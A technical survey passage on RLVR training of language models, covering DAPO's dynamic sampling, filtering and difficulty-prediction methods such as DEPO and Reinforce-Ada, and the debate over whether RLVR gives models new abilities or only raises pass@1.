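Suppose the batch needs 512 groups, as DAPO's does, and 40% of groups are uniform. The first pass yields about 307 mixed groups, so the trainer draws another 512 problems and ends up with about 614. It has generated 16,384 attempts to train on 8,192. Part of this excess comes from drawing problems in whole batches, since about 853 would have been enough. *Attention as a Compass* (2025) criticises DAPO for needing several rounds of generation and because it can throw away usable groups when more survive than the batch can hold.

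DAPO's filter counts correct answers and ignores other differences in reward. The recipe also has a length penalty, which takes up to one point off an attempt that runs into the last 4,096 tokens before the limit. The filter discards a group of 16 correct answers even when the length penalty gives them different rewards, which GRPO could use to teach the model to be brief.

Other teams have changed the refill step. *ReToolSQL* (2026), which trains models to turn questions into database queries, uses a single round. It draws 12 times as many problems as it needs, generates 16 attempts at each, and fills the batch with mixed groups, leaving places empty if there are too few. This avoids waiting for a second round, but 12-fold generation is excessive unless mixed groups are very rare. *State2State* (2026), which trains agents, keeps DAPO's repeated draws but limits how many batches the trainer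 may generate. A limit seems sensible, since a model that solves nearly everything in its training set could otherwise keep the loop running for a very long time.

### The DAPO experiment

*DAPO* trained the base model Qwen2.5-32B on about 17,000 mathematics problems, rewritten where necessary so that every answer was an integer. The team tested the trained models on AIME 2024, answering each question 32 times and averaging the results. Plain GRPO scored 30%. The team then added its changes one after another, keeping the earlier ones in place:

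| Recipe | AIME 2024 | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 30 | |
| + ignore attempts cut off at the length limit | 36 | +6 |
| + clip-higher | 38 | +2 |
| + gradual penalty for very long attempts | 41 | +3 |
| + token-level loss | 42 | +1 |
| + dynamic sampling | 50 | +8 |

The final score beat the 47% that DeepSeek had reported for the same base model, and training took half as many steps. Dynamic sampling has the largest gain in the table, at eight points, but that figure may not be its true effect.

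The table doesn't support that conclusion, because it shows the changes added in only one order. The eight points are the effect of adding dynamic sampling to a recipe that already had the other changes, and it might add more or less to plain GRPO. Clip-higher, for example, makes a model's attempts more varied, which should affect how many groups are uniform. A better test would add dynamic sampling alone to plain GRPO and remove it alone from the full recipe, with several training runs of each. The table gives one score per recipe and no measure of how much scores vary between runs. Answering each question 32 times makes the test score less random but doesn't reduce the variation between training runs. AIME 2024 also has only 30 questions, so eight points is between two and three questions.

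The table also lists neither the number of steps nor the compute behind each score, so it doesn't show whether the methods were compared at equal steps or equal compute. These comparisons differ because a step with dynamic sampling uses more generated attempts than a step without it.

The team did run one direct comparison, training a baseline recipe with and without dynamic sampling. They report that dynamic sampling generated more attempts but reached the same performance in fewer steps and less time. This is good evidence that dynamic sampling speeds up training, but not that it makes the final model eight points better.

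### What the discarded attempts cost

If a share u of groups is uniform, the trainer has to generate 1/(1 − u) groups on average for each one it keeps. At the shares measured for the Qwen3 models, that is about 2.9 groups for the smallest model and 2.0 to 2.3 for the others. Bay and Yearick needed 3.5 times the usual number of groups in a simulated run, but their simulation used no language model, and each "problem" was just an adjustable pass rate. For a problem with a pass rate of 1% and groups of 16, the trainer has to generate 6.7 groups on average, or about 108 attempts, to get a mixed one.

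*DAPO* argues that the extra generation need not slow training down. If the trainer has to wait for every attempt in a batch to finish, the time depends mainly on a few very long attempts, and many processors sit idle near the end. Those processors can work on extra problems in the meantime, which adds little time. But this works only for problems generated in the same round, because a second round has to wait for its own longest attempts. *Anti-Length Shift* gives these delays as a reason for avoiding DAPO's procedure, and instead uses the recent share of mixed groups to predict how many problems to draw.

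The argument is also weaker for systems with little idle time, because every discarded attempt takes processor time from another attempt. *Olmo 3* (2025), a report on open models from the Allen Institute for AI, describes such a system, which starts a new attempt as soon as another finishes. The average attempt was 14,628 tokens long and the limit was about 32,000, so waiting for each whole batch to finish could have wasted up to 54% of the compute.

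Generation used about five times as much compute as the updates did for the 32-billion-parameter Olmo model, and about 14 times as much for the 7-billion-parameter model. In one representative run, a step took 1,000 seconds, of which the updates took 125. Discarding a uniform group before the update saves some of the update compute but none of the much larger amount used for generation.

### Does it change which problems the model learns from?

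A problem with pass rate p survives the filter with probability 1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G, where G is the group size. With groups of 16, this is almost 100% at a pass rate of 0.5, 81% at 0.1, and 15% at 0.01. If half the problems in a training set have a pass rate of 0.5 and the other half 0.01, filtering reduces the harder half to about 13% of the batch.

But the same is true of plain GRPO. Uniform groups contribute nothing there either, so the hard problems affect the model in only 15% of their appearances whether or not the trainer filters. Write ḡ for the average update from one group, counting uniform groups as zero. Plain GRPO averages over all groups and moves the model by ḡ. Dynamic sampling averages over the mixed groups alone and moves it by

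ḡ / (1 − u).

On average, this is a longer step in the same direction, leaving aside clipping, length normalization and any KL or entropy terms. The estimate is also less noisy. If half the groups are uniform, a batch of 512 contains 512 useful groups with dynamic sampling, compared with 256 in plain GRPO. Plain GRPO could reduce the noise equally by drawing 1,024 problems per batch. Dynamic sampling therefore works like a batch size that grows automatically as more groups become uniform.

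Filtering without a refill does even less. *RAGEN-2* (2026) sets this out formally for a general filter applied after generation. The filter removes some groups from the update but doesn't change which attempts the model generates, and dividing by the number of kept groups only changes the size of the update step.

Hard problems get fewer chances than easy ones under any of these methods. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) counted how often problems produced a mixed group in training runs with eight attempts per problem. Problems classed as "unlearnable" produced one in an average of 2.14 steps per run, compared with 3.13 for learnable problems and 5.26 for easy ones. The paper concludes that a total lack of usable updates can't explain why the unlearnable problems failed to improve. That seems right, although two updates per run is not many.

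### Filters that go further

Some recipes also remove problems that would produce mixed groups, which changes what the model learns from. *ReNCE* (2026) keeps a problem only if the model fails at least half of its attempts but not all of them. This worked significantly better than removing only the uniform groups, at least with the paper's own training objective, which isn't GRPO. The recipe also permanently drops any problem on which more than 80% of attempts pass.

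*INTELLECT-2* (2025) filtered its problems before training began. With the original set of mathematics problems, the rewards of a 7-billion-parameter model barely rose. The team then removed the problems on which none or more than four of eight attempts had passed, and the rewards rose significantly. Some of this improvement may come from the change in the training set itself, because rewards have more room to rise once the problems the model already solves are gone.

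A filter applied before training removes problems permanently, while dynamic sampling discards only the attempts, so the same problems can come up again. If the filter drops every problem that fails all eight attempts, it would remove about 43% of those with a pass rate of 0.1. Many of them might have become useful a few hundred steps later.

### Tests against plain GRPO

If dynamic sampling mostly acts as a larger batch, it should help a lot in some runs and very little in others. Results from small models fit this. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) compared GRPO with DAPO on a Qwen mathematics model with 1.5 billion parameters. Average accuracy over eight attempts was 34.0% for GRPO and 34.1% for DAPO, and pass@8 was 60.9% for GRPO and 61.0% for DAPO. DAPO took 26.1 minutes per step, compared with 34.3 for GRPO, and used a quarter less compute. This is a little surprising, because DAPO does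 extra generation. The saving probably comes from skipping the update work on uniform groups, though in a setup like Olmo's that saving would be too small to matter.

Mohri, Globerson and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Aware Learning*, found that filtering with a refill made a model of the same size slightly worse. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct on DAPO's own problems and took the best checkpoint from each run:

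| Benchmark | Plain GRPO | With filtering and refill |
|---|---|---|
| AIME, 1983–2024 | 61.3 | 58.1 |
| AMC | 64.1 | 64.7 |
| MATH | 73.2 | 73.2 |
| GSM8K | 86.2 | 86.1 |
| Average | 71.2 | 70.6 |

Almost all of the difference comes from AIME. The paper mainly studies a different method, which trains more often on short attempts with large advantages. Mohri and colleagues tried two versions of this method with and without filtering, and the average was lower with filtering by 4.2 points in one version and 0.4 in the other. They then left filtering out of their experiments with 4- and 8-billion-parameter models, so the paper doesn't show whether the result holds at larger sizes.

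I would not read much into an average loss of 0.6 points, especially for a model already trained heavily on mathematics. But DAPO's eight-point gain doesn't carry over to every model.

The largest controlled study is by Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, who spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours comparing training recipes. They fitted an S-shaped curve to each run, with the pass rate R on 1,000 held-out problems as a function of compute C:

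R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B).

R₀ is the starting pass rate, and A is the ceiling that the run approaches. B and C_mid describe how quickly it approaches that ceiling. The curve therefore shows whether a recipe raises the ceiling or only speeds up the approach to it.

Khatri and colleagues found that an 8-billion-parameter model reached a higher ceiling when they left uniform groups out of the loss than when they counted them as zeros. They did not refill the batch as DAPO does, because they considered the effect similar to that of a larger batch, which agrees with the calculation above. In separate tests, larger batches raised the ceiling but slowed progress at first. They also raised the ceiling by permanently removing problems once their pass rate reached 0.9, reasoning that a problem that has become easy usually stays easy.

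They combined the best choices into a recipe called ScaleRL and then reversed them one at a time, in runs of 16,000 GPU-hours each. Most of these variants approached a similar ceiling and differed mainly in how efficiently they reached it. Three identical runs of the full recipe suggested an error margin of about 0.02 in the ceiling. So filtering seems to help less once the rest of the recipe is good, and then mostly by making training faster. This matches DAPO's direct comparison better than it matches the eight points in DAPO's table.

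### What published recipes do now

The teams behind large training recipes agree that uniform groups are a problem but handle them differently. *Olmo 3* drops them and keeps the batch full with what it calls active sampling. Its generators run continuously, so the trainer can queue new problems as it filters out uniform groups, without stopping for a second round. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the team also tested every problem eight times before training and removed those with a pass rate above 62.5%. The team had no time to repeat the test for the 32-billion-parameter model, which started from the same filtered problems and relied on active sampling for further filtering.

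*Orchard* (2026), an open recipe for training software-engineering agents, combines the two kinds of filter in a similar way. Its starting model solved 22% of the available tasks on the first try. The team kept only tasks with an estimated pass rate above zero and no higher than 0.5, which left about 2,000. During training, the recipe drops groups with no usable signal and replaces them from a surplus of tasks. Agents also need this second filter because an attempt can fail when its sandbox times out or the system shuts down its container, so a group of failures may reflect the state of the servers more than the difficulty of the task.

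*Each Prompt Matters* (2025), which covers a mixture-of-experts model with hundreds of billions of parameters, argues against discarding so much data. The team instead generated more attempts per problem, which cut the rate of uniform groups by 17%. About 5% of groups were still uniform after all the team's changes.

Larger groups also have a drawback, because a fixed number of attempts then covers fewer problems. Khatri and colleagues' standard batch has 768 attempts. If every problem has a pass rate of 0.1, groups of 8 cover 96 problems and yield about 55 mixed groups. With groups of 32, nearly every group is mixed, but the batch covers only 24 problems and yields about 23 mixed groups. Khatri and colleagues tried groups of 8, 16, 24 and 32 with the total number of attempts held fixed, and the fitted curves hardly changed. They add that clearer differences might appear with much larger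 batches.

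## Can the wasted attempts be predicted, moved or made useful?

Dynamic sampling filters out uniform groups, in which every attempt passes or every attempt fails, only after the trainer has generated and graded the attempts. Some methods try to predict which problems will produce uniform groups and skip them. Others give hard problems more attempts to make a pass more likely, and a few try to learn from the uniform groups themselves. The right choice depends on why a group is uniform. The trainer should skip a problem if the model has nothing left to learn from it, but not if the group was merely too small to include both passes and failures, because the problem is still useful.

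### Does a uniform group mean the problem is useless?

*Reinforce-Ada* argues that many groups are uniform only because they contain too few samples. On a subset of OpenR1, a collection of mathematics problems, the base model Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B solved 26.5% of problems with one attempt each, but 81.3% at least once in 256 attempts. More samples also expose failures on problems that seem easy. A checkpoint from later in training passed all four attempts on 35.3% of the problems, but all 256 on only 10.2%.

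The same paper retested the base model on 5,000 problems that it had solved at least once in 16 earlier attempts. This time, the model failed all 16 attempts on 984 of them, so a filter that drops problems after 16 straight failures would have removed those 984. After ordinary GRPO training, the model's accuracy on them averaged 34%. They came from the training set, so the figure shows only that the model could learn them.

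Models learn some problems slowly even when some of their attempts pass, and earlier researchers had labelled a group of these problems "unlearnable". *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* followed the group through five training runs of a model with 0.5 billion parameters. Average reward on these problems rose by 0.04 per 100 steps, compared with 0.11 for problems labelled learnable and 0.38 for easy ones. Of the 156 problems in one part of the analysis, 35 got at least as many usable updates as the average learnable problem and still improved slowly, which nobody has yet explained.

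The labels are also much less reliable than their name suggests. The paper calls a problem hard if the model passes at most 10% of its attempts. If two people label the same problems with the same model, their sets of hard problems will differ because their samples differ. The paper measures agreement by dividing the number of problems in both sets by the number in at least one. The expected agreement is 0.63 with 8 attempts per problem and 0.73 with 16. In a direct test with 128 attempts it was 0.88, and reaching 0.90 is projected to take 242. These numbers depend on how many problems lie near the cutoff, so they would change with another model or training set.

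Noisy labels may do less harm in training than in claims about particular problems. The paper compared a filter that removed 5% of the usable training signal with one that removed 28%. The trained models differed by less than one point of accuracy, though the experiment was too small to measure a difference of that size. A method that predicts difficulty may therefore need to be only roughly accurate.

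### Skipping problems before generating anything

A predictor needs something to aim for, and the usual target is p(1 − p), which researchers call *learnability*. A group of G attempts with m passes contains m(G − m) pairs made up of one pass and one fail. These pairs are the contrast that GRPO and RLOO learn from. Any two attempts differ with probability 2p(1 − p), since either one can be the pass, and a group has G(G − 1)/2 pairs in all. The expected number of pass–fail pairs is therefore

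G(G − 1) p(1 − p).

Eight attempts give an average of 14 pairs with one correct and one incorrect answer at a pass rate of 0.5, about 5 at 0.1, and 0.6 at 0.01. If the trainer subtracts the group mean without dividing by the standard deviation, the average strength of the update is also proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the pass rate. GRPO does divide by the standard deviation, which weakens the preference for problems with middling pass rates. p(1 − p) measures how much the results of the current attempts vary, and a high value doesn't guarantee that training on a problem will help with others.

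The simplest predictor is a problem's own history. GRESO, a method from 2025, skips problems that recently produced uniform groups. It does so at random, so a skipped problem can come back later. Okonkwo, Nomand and colleagues (2026), in *Prompts Live on an Arc*, compared it with dynamic sampling and with their own method, ARCUS, over 300 updates of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B:

| Method | Attempts generated, relative to GRPO | Average accuracy |
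|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 1.00 | 34.8 |
| GRESO | 1.97 | 35.8 |
| Dynamic sampling | 2.94 | 36.5 |
| ARCUS, same budget as GRPO | 1.00 | 37.0 |
| ARCUS | 1.25 | 37.6 |

GRESO generated a third fewer attempts than dynamic sampling but also gained less. Relying on a problem's history has a weakness, because the record goes out of date as the model improves. ARCUS therefore estimates every problem's pass rate, along with the uncertainty, and raises the estimates between visits at the rate the model seems to be improving. It then favours problems with estimates near a target. The comparison comes from the team that designed ARCUS, but the saving over dynamic sampling is large.

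Okonkwo and colleagues also prove that choosing problems in advance changes the objective. A rule that rarely samples hard problems gives them less weight, including those that would have produced a mixed group. Discarding uniform groups after generation, by contrast, does not change the average direction of the update, as the previous section explained.

#### DEPO: predicting difficulty from the text

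*Difficulty-Estimated Policy Optimization* (DEPO; Zhao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) predicts difficulty from the wording of a problem, so it can estimate the difficulty of problems the model has never attempted. It trains a small estimator, based on the text encoder BERT, alongside the main model. The estimator predicts the share of attempts that will pass and the main model's perplexity on the problem, a measure of how poorly that model predicts the text. It learns pass rates from the verifier's marks in normal training, so it needs no extra attempts.

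An estimator trained this way could end up predicting the average pass rate for every problem. To prevent that, a ranking loss penalises it whenever its predicted pass rate for a harder problem isn't lower than for an easier one by a set margin. For the first 100 steps, the estimator learns but doesn't filter problems, because its early guesses would throw out good ones. After that, the trainer generates attempts only for problems with a predicted pass rate between 0.2 and 0.8.

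The main experiment trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct for 1,000 steps on DAPO's problems, with eight attempts at each:

| Method | Average accuracy | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 37.9 | 528 |
| DAPO | 39.8 | 905 |
| DEPO | 39.4 | 530 |
| DAPO with DEPO's filter in place of dynamic sampling | 40.3 | 530 |

DEPO got most of DAPO's gain while adding about 4 seconds to a step of roughly two minutes, compared with 90 seconds for DAPO. The last row is harder to interpret, because the table has no run that includes DAPO's other changes without a filter. On a 7-billion-parameter model, the gains over GRPO were smaller, at 0.3, 0.8 and 1.5 points on three training sets. The smallest gain came from training on DAPO's problems, most of which were already of moderate difficulty for that model.

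Without the perplexity task, accuracy was 38.0, hardly better than plain GRPO. The cutoffs are stricter than necessary to avoid uniform groups. With eight attempts, a problem with a pass rate of 0.1 gives a mixed group 57% of the time, but DEPO would skip it if the estimate were accurate. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge this and say they chose the range to allow for noisy estimates.

#### A probe of the model before training

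Both GRESO and DEPO ask how hard a problem is now. Ellison, Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *Where Groups Split*, try to predict how hard it will be later. They first train a copy of the model briefly, for six passes over 512 randomly chosen problems. Then they make four attempts at every problem in the full set with the original model and four with the trained copy. From k passes they estimate the pass rate as (k + ½)/5, so that four failures give 0.1 instead of zero. With p₀ for the original's estimated pass rate and p₁ for the copy's, the score of a problem is

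(1 − p₁^G − (1 − p₁)^G) × ((1 − p₀)^G − (1 − p₁)^G),

or zero if the pass rate fell. The first factor is the chance of a mixed group after the short training, and the second is how much the chance of complete failure has dropped.

A problem whose pass rate rises from 0.05 to 0.20 scores 0.41 with groups of eight. One that rises from 0.55 to 0.92 scores 0.001 despite the larger gain, because a group was never likely to fail completely and some will soon pass on every attempt. The main run samples high-scoring problems more often but draws a quarter of its samples uniformly from all problems, so no problem is dropped.

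On mathematics with Qwen3-1.7B, the method raised accuracy from 37.7% to 39.5% and the share of mixed groups from 46% to 61%. Dynamic sampling alone reached 38.5%, and the two together reached 40.1%. The probe used 14.7% as many attempts as the main run, mostly to test the whole problem set twice. The main run matched plain GRPO's best accuracy after 68.5% of the usual training, so the method needed roughly 15% fewer attempts overall.

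Ellison and colleagues also tested whether the score adds information beyond the starting pass rate. They took the third of the problems with the lowest starting rates, split it by score, and trained a model on each half. The model trained on the high-scoring half reached 40.1% accuracy, and the one trained on the low-scoring half reached 32.8%. Part of this large gap may reflect differences in difficulty that the starting pass rate missed. Four attempts give a very poor estimate of that rate, so some problems in the high-scoring half were probably easier from the beginning, and the second test only revealed this.

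### Moving attempts to the hard problems

*Reinforce-Ada* keeps the hard problems and gives them a larger share of the attempts. Its first version estimates pass rates from past results. For each problem the trainer stores a count of attempts N and a count of passes K. When the problem comes up again and passes k of n new attempts, the counts become

N ← λN + n and K ← λK + k,

where λ is between 0 and 1, so old results gradually fade as the model changes. The estimated pass rate is

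p̂ = (K + α) / (N + α + β).

The constants α and β come from a Beta prior and act like a few imaginary passes and failures. Suppose both are 1 and λ is 0.5. A problem that passed two of eight attempts last time and none of eight this time has K = 1 and N = 12, which gives an estimate of 2/14, or 14%. The estimate never reaches zero, so the trainer never drops a problem completely.

The trainer then assigns attempts in proportion to 1/√p̂, within a minimum and a maximum. The square root comes from minimising noise. The method's log objective weights each problem by 1/p, so with n attempts the noise from one problem is proportional to (1 − p)/(np). For a fixed total of attempts, the total noise is smallest when n is proportional to √((1 − p)/p). For hard problems, where p is small, this is close to the paper's rule of 1/√p. The allocation supplies only one factor of 1/√p in the 1/p weight,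 so the trainer multiplies the advantages by the other.

The effect is easiest to see with three problems and 21 attempts:

| Pass rate | Equal split | Chance of a mixed group | Split by 1/√p | Chance of a mixed group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.64 | 7 | 96% | 3 | 69% |
| 0.16 | 7 | 70% | 6 | 65% |
| 0.04 | 7 | 25% | 12 | 39% |

The new split produces slightly fewer mixed groups in total, but more of them come from the hardest problem. It therefore mainly changes which problems produce uniform groups, rather than reducing their number. The paper also tested a split proportional to 1/p, but this gave the hardest problems so many attempts that failures dominated the batch.

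The second version needs no estimate. A trainer that samples until the first pass makes 1/p attempts on average on a problem with pass rate p, so it automatically makes more attempts on hard problems. The trainer works in rounds and drops a problem once it has enough passes or, in the "balanced" variant, enough passes and enough failures. In the experiments, it made at most 32 attempts per problem. It computed the mean reward from all the attempts but trained on only four of them, half right and half wrong where possible. Even 32 attempts have just a 28% chance of producing a pass on a problem with a 1% pass rate, so the trainer still finds no pass on many of the problems that the base model solved only within 256 attempts.

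The results for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B were as follows:

| Method | Average accuracy | Seconds per step |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO, 4 attempts | 45.3 | 102 |
| GRPO, 8 attempts | 46.1 | |
| GRPO, 16 attempts | 47.3 | |
| DAPO | 45.9 | |
| Allocation by estimated pass rate | 46.5 | 128 |
| Stop after enough passes | 46.1 | 228 |
| Stop after enough passes and failures | 47.6 | 290 |

In the only comparison at roughly equal budget, allocation by estimated pass rate beat GRPO with eight attempts by 0.4 points, with no measure of how much scores vary between runs. The balanced stopping rule did better, slightly beating GRPO with 16 attempts per problem while generating about 8 to 10, by the paper's estimate. But its rounds run one after another, and each step took 2.8 times as long as a GRPO step with four attempts. A version that didn't wait for each round to finish would presumably be faster.

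On all four models in the study, the balanced rule also beat the rule that stops after enough passes. Late in training most attempts pass, so a rule that requires only passes stops almost at once and leaves groups with no failures. The balanced rule keeps sampling to find a failure, so the number of attempts it needs rises again after about 300 steps.

### Are hard problems worth the extra attempts?

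*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* gives some reason for doubt. It sorted the MATH training problems by whether the base model passed all, some or none of eight attempts, then trained on each set with the same number of attempts. The table gives average accuracy over five benchmarks:

| Model | Before training | All problems | Passed all 8 | Passed some | Passed none |
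|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 30.9 | 37.6 | 33.6 | 38.1 | 31.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 36.1 | 46.7 | 43.0 | 47.6 | 35.5 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B-Instruct | 21.3 | 20.8 | 20.8 | 21.3 | 19.7 |

Training only on the hardest set barely helped, and it made two of the models worse. The middle set was best each time, but it beat the full training set by less than a point. So hard problems are poor training material by themselves, but leaving them in a mixed set does little harm. Surprisingly, the easy set raised the larger Qwen model's score by almost seven points, even though every problem in it had been solved in eight out of eight attempts. Many of those problems must still have produced some failed attempts for the model to learn from during training.

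This doesn't refute *Reinforce-Ada*, because each hard problem got only eight attempts, too few to find many passes. But that paper's own results are similar. When the 1.5-billion-parameter model was trained only on problems with one or two passes in 16 attempts, the balanced rule beat four-attempt GRPO by 3.6 points, a bigger margin than on the ordinary training set. Extra attempts therefore helped more on hard problems, but the balanced rule still reached lower accuracy with the hard set than with the ordinary one (45.5% compared with 47.6%).

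The difficulty study also trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B in thirty separate runs, each on a single problem, with ten problems from each set. The best and worst runs both used problems from the hardest set, and reached average accuracies of 39.8% and 26.0%, compared with 31.1% before training. The problem in the best run had a pass rate of 43% at the start of training. At that rate, eight attempts in a row would all fail about 1% of the time, so the problem was probably of ordinary difficulty and was labeled as hard by chance.

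In the worst run, the pass rate on the training problem rose from 2% to 100% while accuracy on the MATH-500 benchmark fell from 64% to 48%. Rare passes are sometimes lucky guesses, and GRPO gives a lone pass a very large advantage. In one harmful run, the attempt that earned the reward stated the right answer with no working, and the model's average response shrank from 511 tokens to 46. Sending more attempts to hard problems will produce more real solutions but also more lucky guesses.

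### Learning from groups that all fail

A group of failures does contain a faint signal. The average of ∇log π over all the model's responses is zero, so the failures have to balance the passes. This makes the average direction of a failed attempt equal to

−∇p / (1 − p).

Lowering the probability of every failed attempt therefore raises the pass rate on average. GRPO gets zero gradient from these attempts only because it compares each one's reward with the mean reward of the group, which is the same when all of them fail. But when the pass rate is low, ∇p is small, and random variation in the wording of eight long attempts is likely to outweigh it.

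Some methods use this signal anyway. N-GRPO, as *Reinforce-Ada* describes it, adds an imaginary correct attempt to the group. If all eight real attempts fail, each gets an advantage of −0.35. RL-ZVP, from the paper *No Prompt Left Behind*, assigns advantages in groups where the verifier gave every attempt the same mark. It uses entropy, which measures how spread out the model's probabilities were at each token, so tokens within one attempt can get different advantages.

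*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* uses a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into thousands of separate features, to find the features most active on words typical of reasoning. When all eight attempts get the same mark, its method (RFGO) replaces the mark with the average strength of these features, so that the attempts get different scores and GRPO can rank them. In groups with mixed marks, it keeps the verifier's marks and uses the features to adjust the weight of each token.

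RFGO averaged 38.4% over the five benchmarks, compared with 36.7% for ordinary training on all the problems. Two more correct answers on the 30-question AIME account for 1.3 points of the 1.7-point gain. The result also combines both parts of the method, so it doesn't show that the substitute reward helped. When every attempt in a group fails, that reward favours wrong attempts that resemble reasoning, and training on these for long seems risky.

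#### Making the problem easier

A safer approach is to change the problem so that some attempts pass. The same study rewrote its hardest problems backwards. If a problem asks what Tim pays for three dozen eggs at $0.50 each, the new version states that he paid $18 and asks for the price of an egg. Each number in a problem can become the unknown in two differently worded versions, so a problem with four numbers gives up to eight new ones. Average accuracy was 36.9% after training on the rewritten problems, compared with 31.9% after training on the originals. The higher score only matches the result of training on the full set, but it comes entirely from problems that had taught the model almost nothing. Some of the benefit may come from having several times as many problems.

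Chen, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Ability Decomposing for Unlocking Large Reasoning Model Effective Reinforcement Learning*, instead break a hard problem into simpler sub-questions. They train one copy of the model, the decomposer, to write the sub-questions. The decomposer earns a reward of 1 if its output has the right format and at least one of several attempts that use the sub-questions reaches the correct answer. The reward doesn't depend on whether the model would have succeeded without help, so a useless set of sub-questions can also earn it on easy problems.

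The decomposer then writes sub-questions for the whole training set, and a second copy of the model trains on the original problems in the usual way. When the average reward on a problem falls below a threshold, this copy also attempts the problem with the sub-questions provided. The trainer keeps a limited number of the correct attempts and teaches the model to produce them without the sub-questions. STaR did something similar in 2022, but its hint was the correct answer, which makes it easy to write reasoning that reaches the answer without justifying it. Sub-questions give away less, but the team found that some of the resulting solutions still weren't rigorous because they ignored cases the sub-questions left out. The team therefore attaches a different instruction to the problem when training on these solutions, to keep this style of reasoning separate from the model's normal reasoning.

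Specific, detailed sub-questions used as hints improved pass@1 more, while broad ones improved pass@k more, perhaps because they leave the model more freedom to find different solutions.

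## Does the training give a model new abilities or make it reach old ones more reliably?

Researchers broadly agree that RLVR raises pass@1. They disagree about whether a trained model can solve problems that its base model couldn't. Part of the confusion comes from running three claims together: that training raises pass@1, that it raises coverage, and that it produces solutions the base model would practically never find. Each row of this table shows one problem whose pass rate rises during training:

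| Change in pass rate | Pass@256 before | Pass@256 after | What the change supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% to 60% | over 99% | over 99% | Higher pass@1 only |
| 0.1% to 5% | 23% | over 99% | Higher pass@1 and coverage |
| One in a billion to 5% | under 0.01% | over 99% | All three claims |

A base model with a 0.1% pass rate on a problem would more likely than not solve it within a thousand attempts, so a gain in coverage doesn't prove that a solution is new. As Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Invisible Leash?*, a language model gives every possible token a probability above zero, so no solution is new in the strict sense. The practical question is whether the base model would find the solution in a feasible number of attempts.

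As of late 2026, overwhelming evidence shows that the training raises pass@1. Coverage has risen in some experiments but fallen in more. The best evidence that the training produces solutions that are new in practice comes from artificial puzzles.

### Curves that cross

The dispute intensified after Yue, Chen and colleagues published *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025). They compared RLVR-trained models, mostly trained by other teams, with their base models by giving each many attempts at the same problems, up to 128 on most mathematics benchmarks and 1,024 on the hardest. The main mathematics models were Qwen2.5 with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Llama-3.1-8B, all trained with GRPO on GSM8K and MATH. The study also covered DAPO's 32-billion-parameter model, two programming models and one that answers questions about images.

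The trained models solved more problems than the base models with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts, k, grew into the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of undergraduate science and mathematics questions, the 32-billion-parameter base model's solve rate at k = 128 was about 9 percentage points higher than the trained model's. On AIME 2024, the trained model's initial lead of nearly 30 points also disappeared. The pattern was the same on the programming and image tests.

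Yue and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves, on 2,000 competition problems from a collection called Omni-MATH, and tested it at several points in the run:

| GRPO steps | Pass@1, 821 held-out problems | Pass@256, held-out | Pass@1, MATH-500 | Pass@256, MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
| 150 | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
| 300 | 27.1 | 66.6 | 75.4 | 96.0 |
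| 450 | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |

Most of the gain in pass@1 came in the first 150 steps, when coverage had hardly changed. Over the next 300 steps, pass@1 on the held-out problems rose by 3 points while pass@256 fell by more than 4. The paper also compared six algorithms, and three of them (PPO, RLOO and REINFORCE++) ended with pass@256 on these problems between 69.2% and 69.7%, no lower than the base model's. The claim that training narrows what a model can solve therefore fits the long training run better than the short ones.

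Lambert called the results a nice confirmation of an existing intuition, according to The Decoder, a technology news site. But he objected that training sets as narrow as MATH and GSM8K can't show the fundamental limits of reinforcement learning. His objection is fair for the main mathematics models, though the study's other models had trained on different data.

### Were the solutions already in the base model?

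Pass@k curves show how many problems each model solves but not which ones, so Yue and colleagues listed the problems that each model solved at least once. On AIME 2024, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems and the trained model solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. In a sample of programming problems, the base model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, including one that the base model had missed.

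They also measured how likely the base model was to write the trained model's solutions. For a response of T tokens, perplexity is

exp(−(1/T) Σ log π(token)),

where π is the base model's probability for each token given the text before it. On two AIME problems, with 16 responses from each model, the trained model's responses had perplexities close to those of the base model's own most typical responses. The paper concludes that the trained model's reasoning paths already exist in the base model's distribution.

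Two problems are weak evidence for that conclusion, and perplexity can easily miss a single new idea because it averages over every token. Suppose a 1,000-token solution depends on one token, and the base model gives that token a probability of one in a million instead of one in two. The base model is then 500,000 times less likely to write the solution, but the solution's perplexity rises by only 1.3%.

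The study's last comparison is with *distillation*, which trains a model on solutions written by a stronger one. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which learned from DeepSeek-R1's responses, had a higher pass@k than its base model at every k tested. Yue and colleagues conclude that distillation differs fundamentally from RLVR because it introduces new reasoning patterns. The result shows that a 7-billion-parameter model could gain coverage and that pass@k can detect the increase. But the teacher was a far larger model that had acquired most of its own skill at competition mathematics through RLVR. The comparison therefore shows what a small model failed to discover by itself, but doesn't establish a limit on RLVR in general.

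Some later studies reach the same conclusion on weaker evidence. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 GSM8K problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got wrong with greedy decoding before training and right afterwards. The base model solved all 29 within 64 sampled attempts per problem. But 23.5% of its individual attempts at these problems were already correct, so there was little reason to expect that they required a new ability. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that Qwen3-14B's pass@64 fell from 66.7% to 63.3% after training, and concludes that RLVR "does not expand" what a model can do. On a 30-problem benchmark, that drop would be one problem, from 20 solved to 19.

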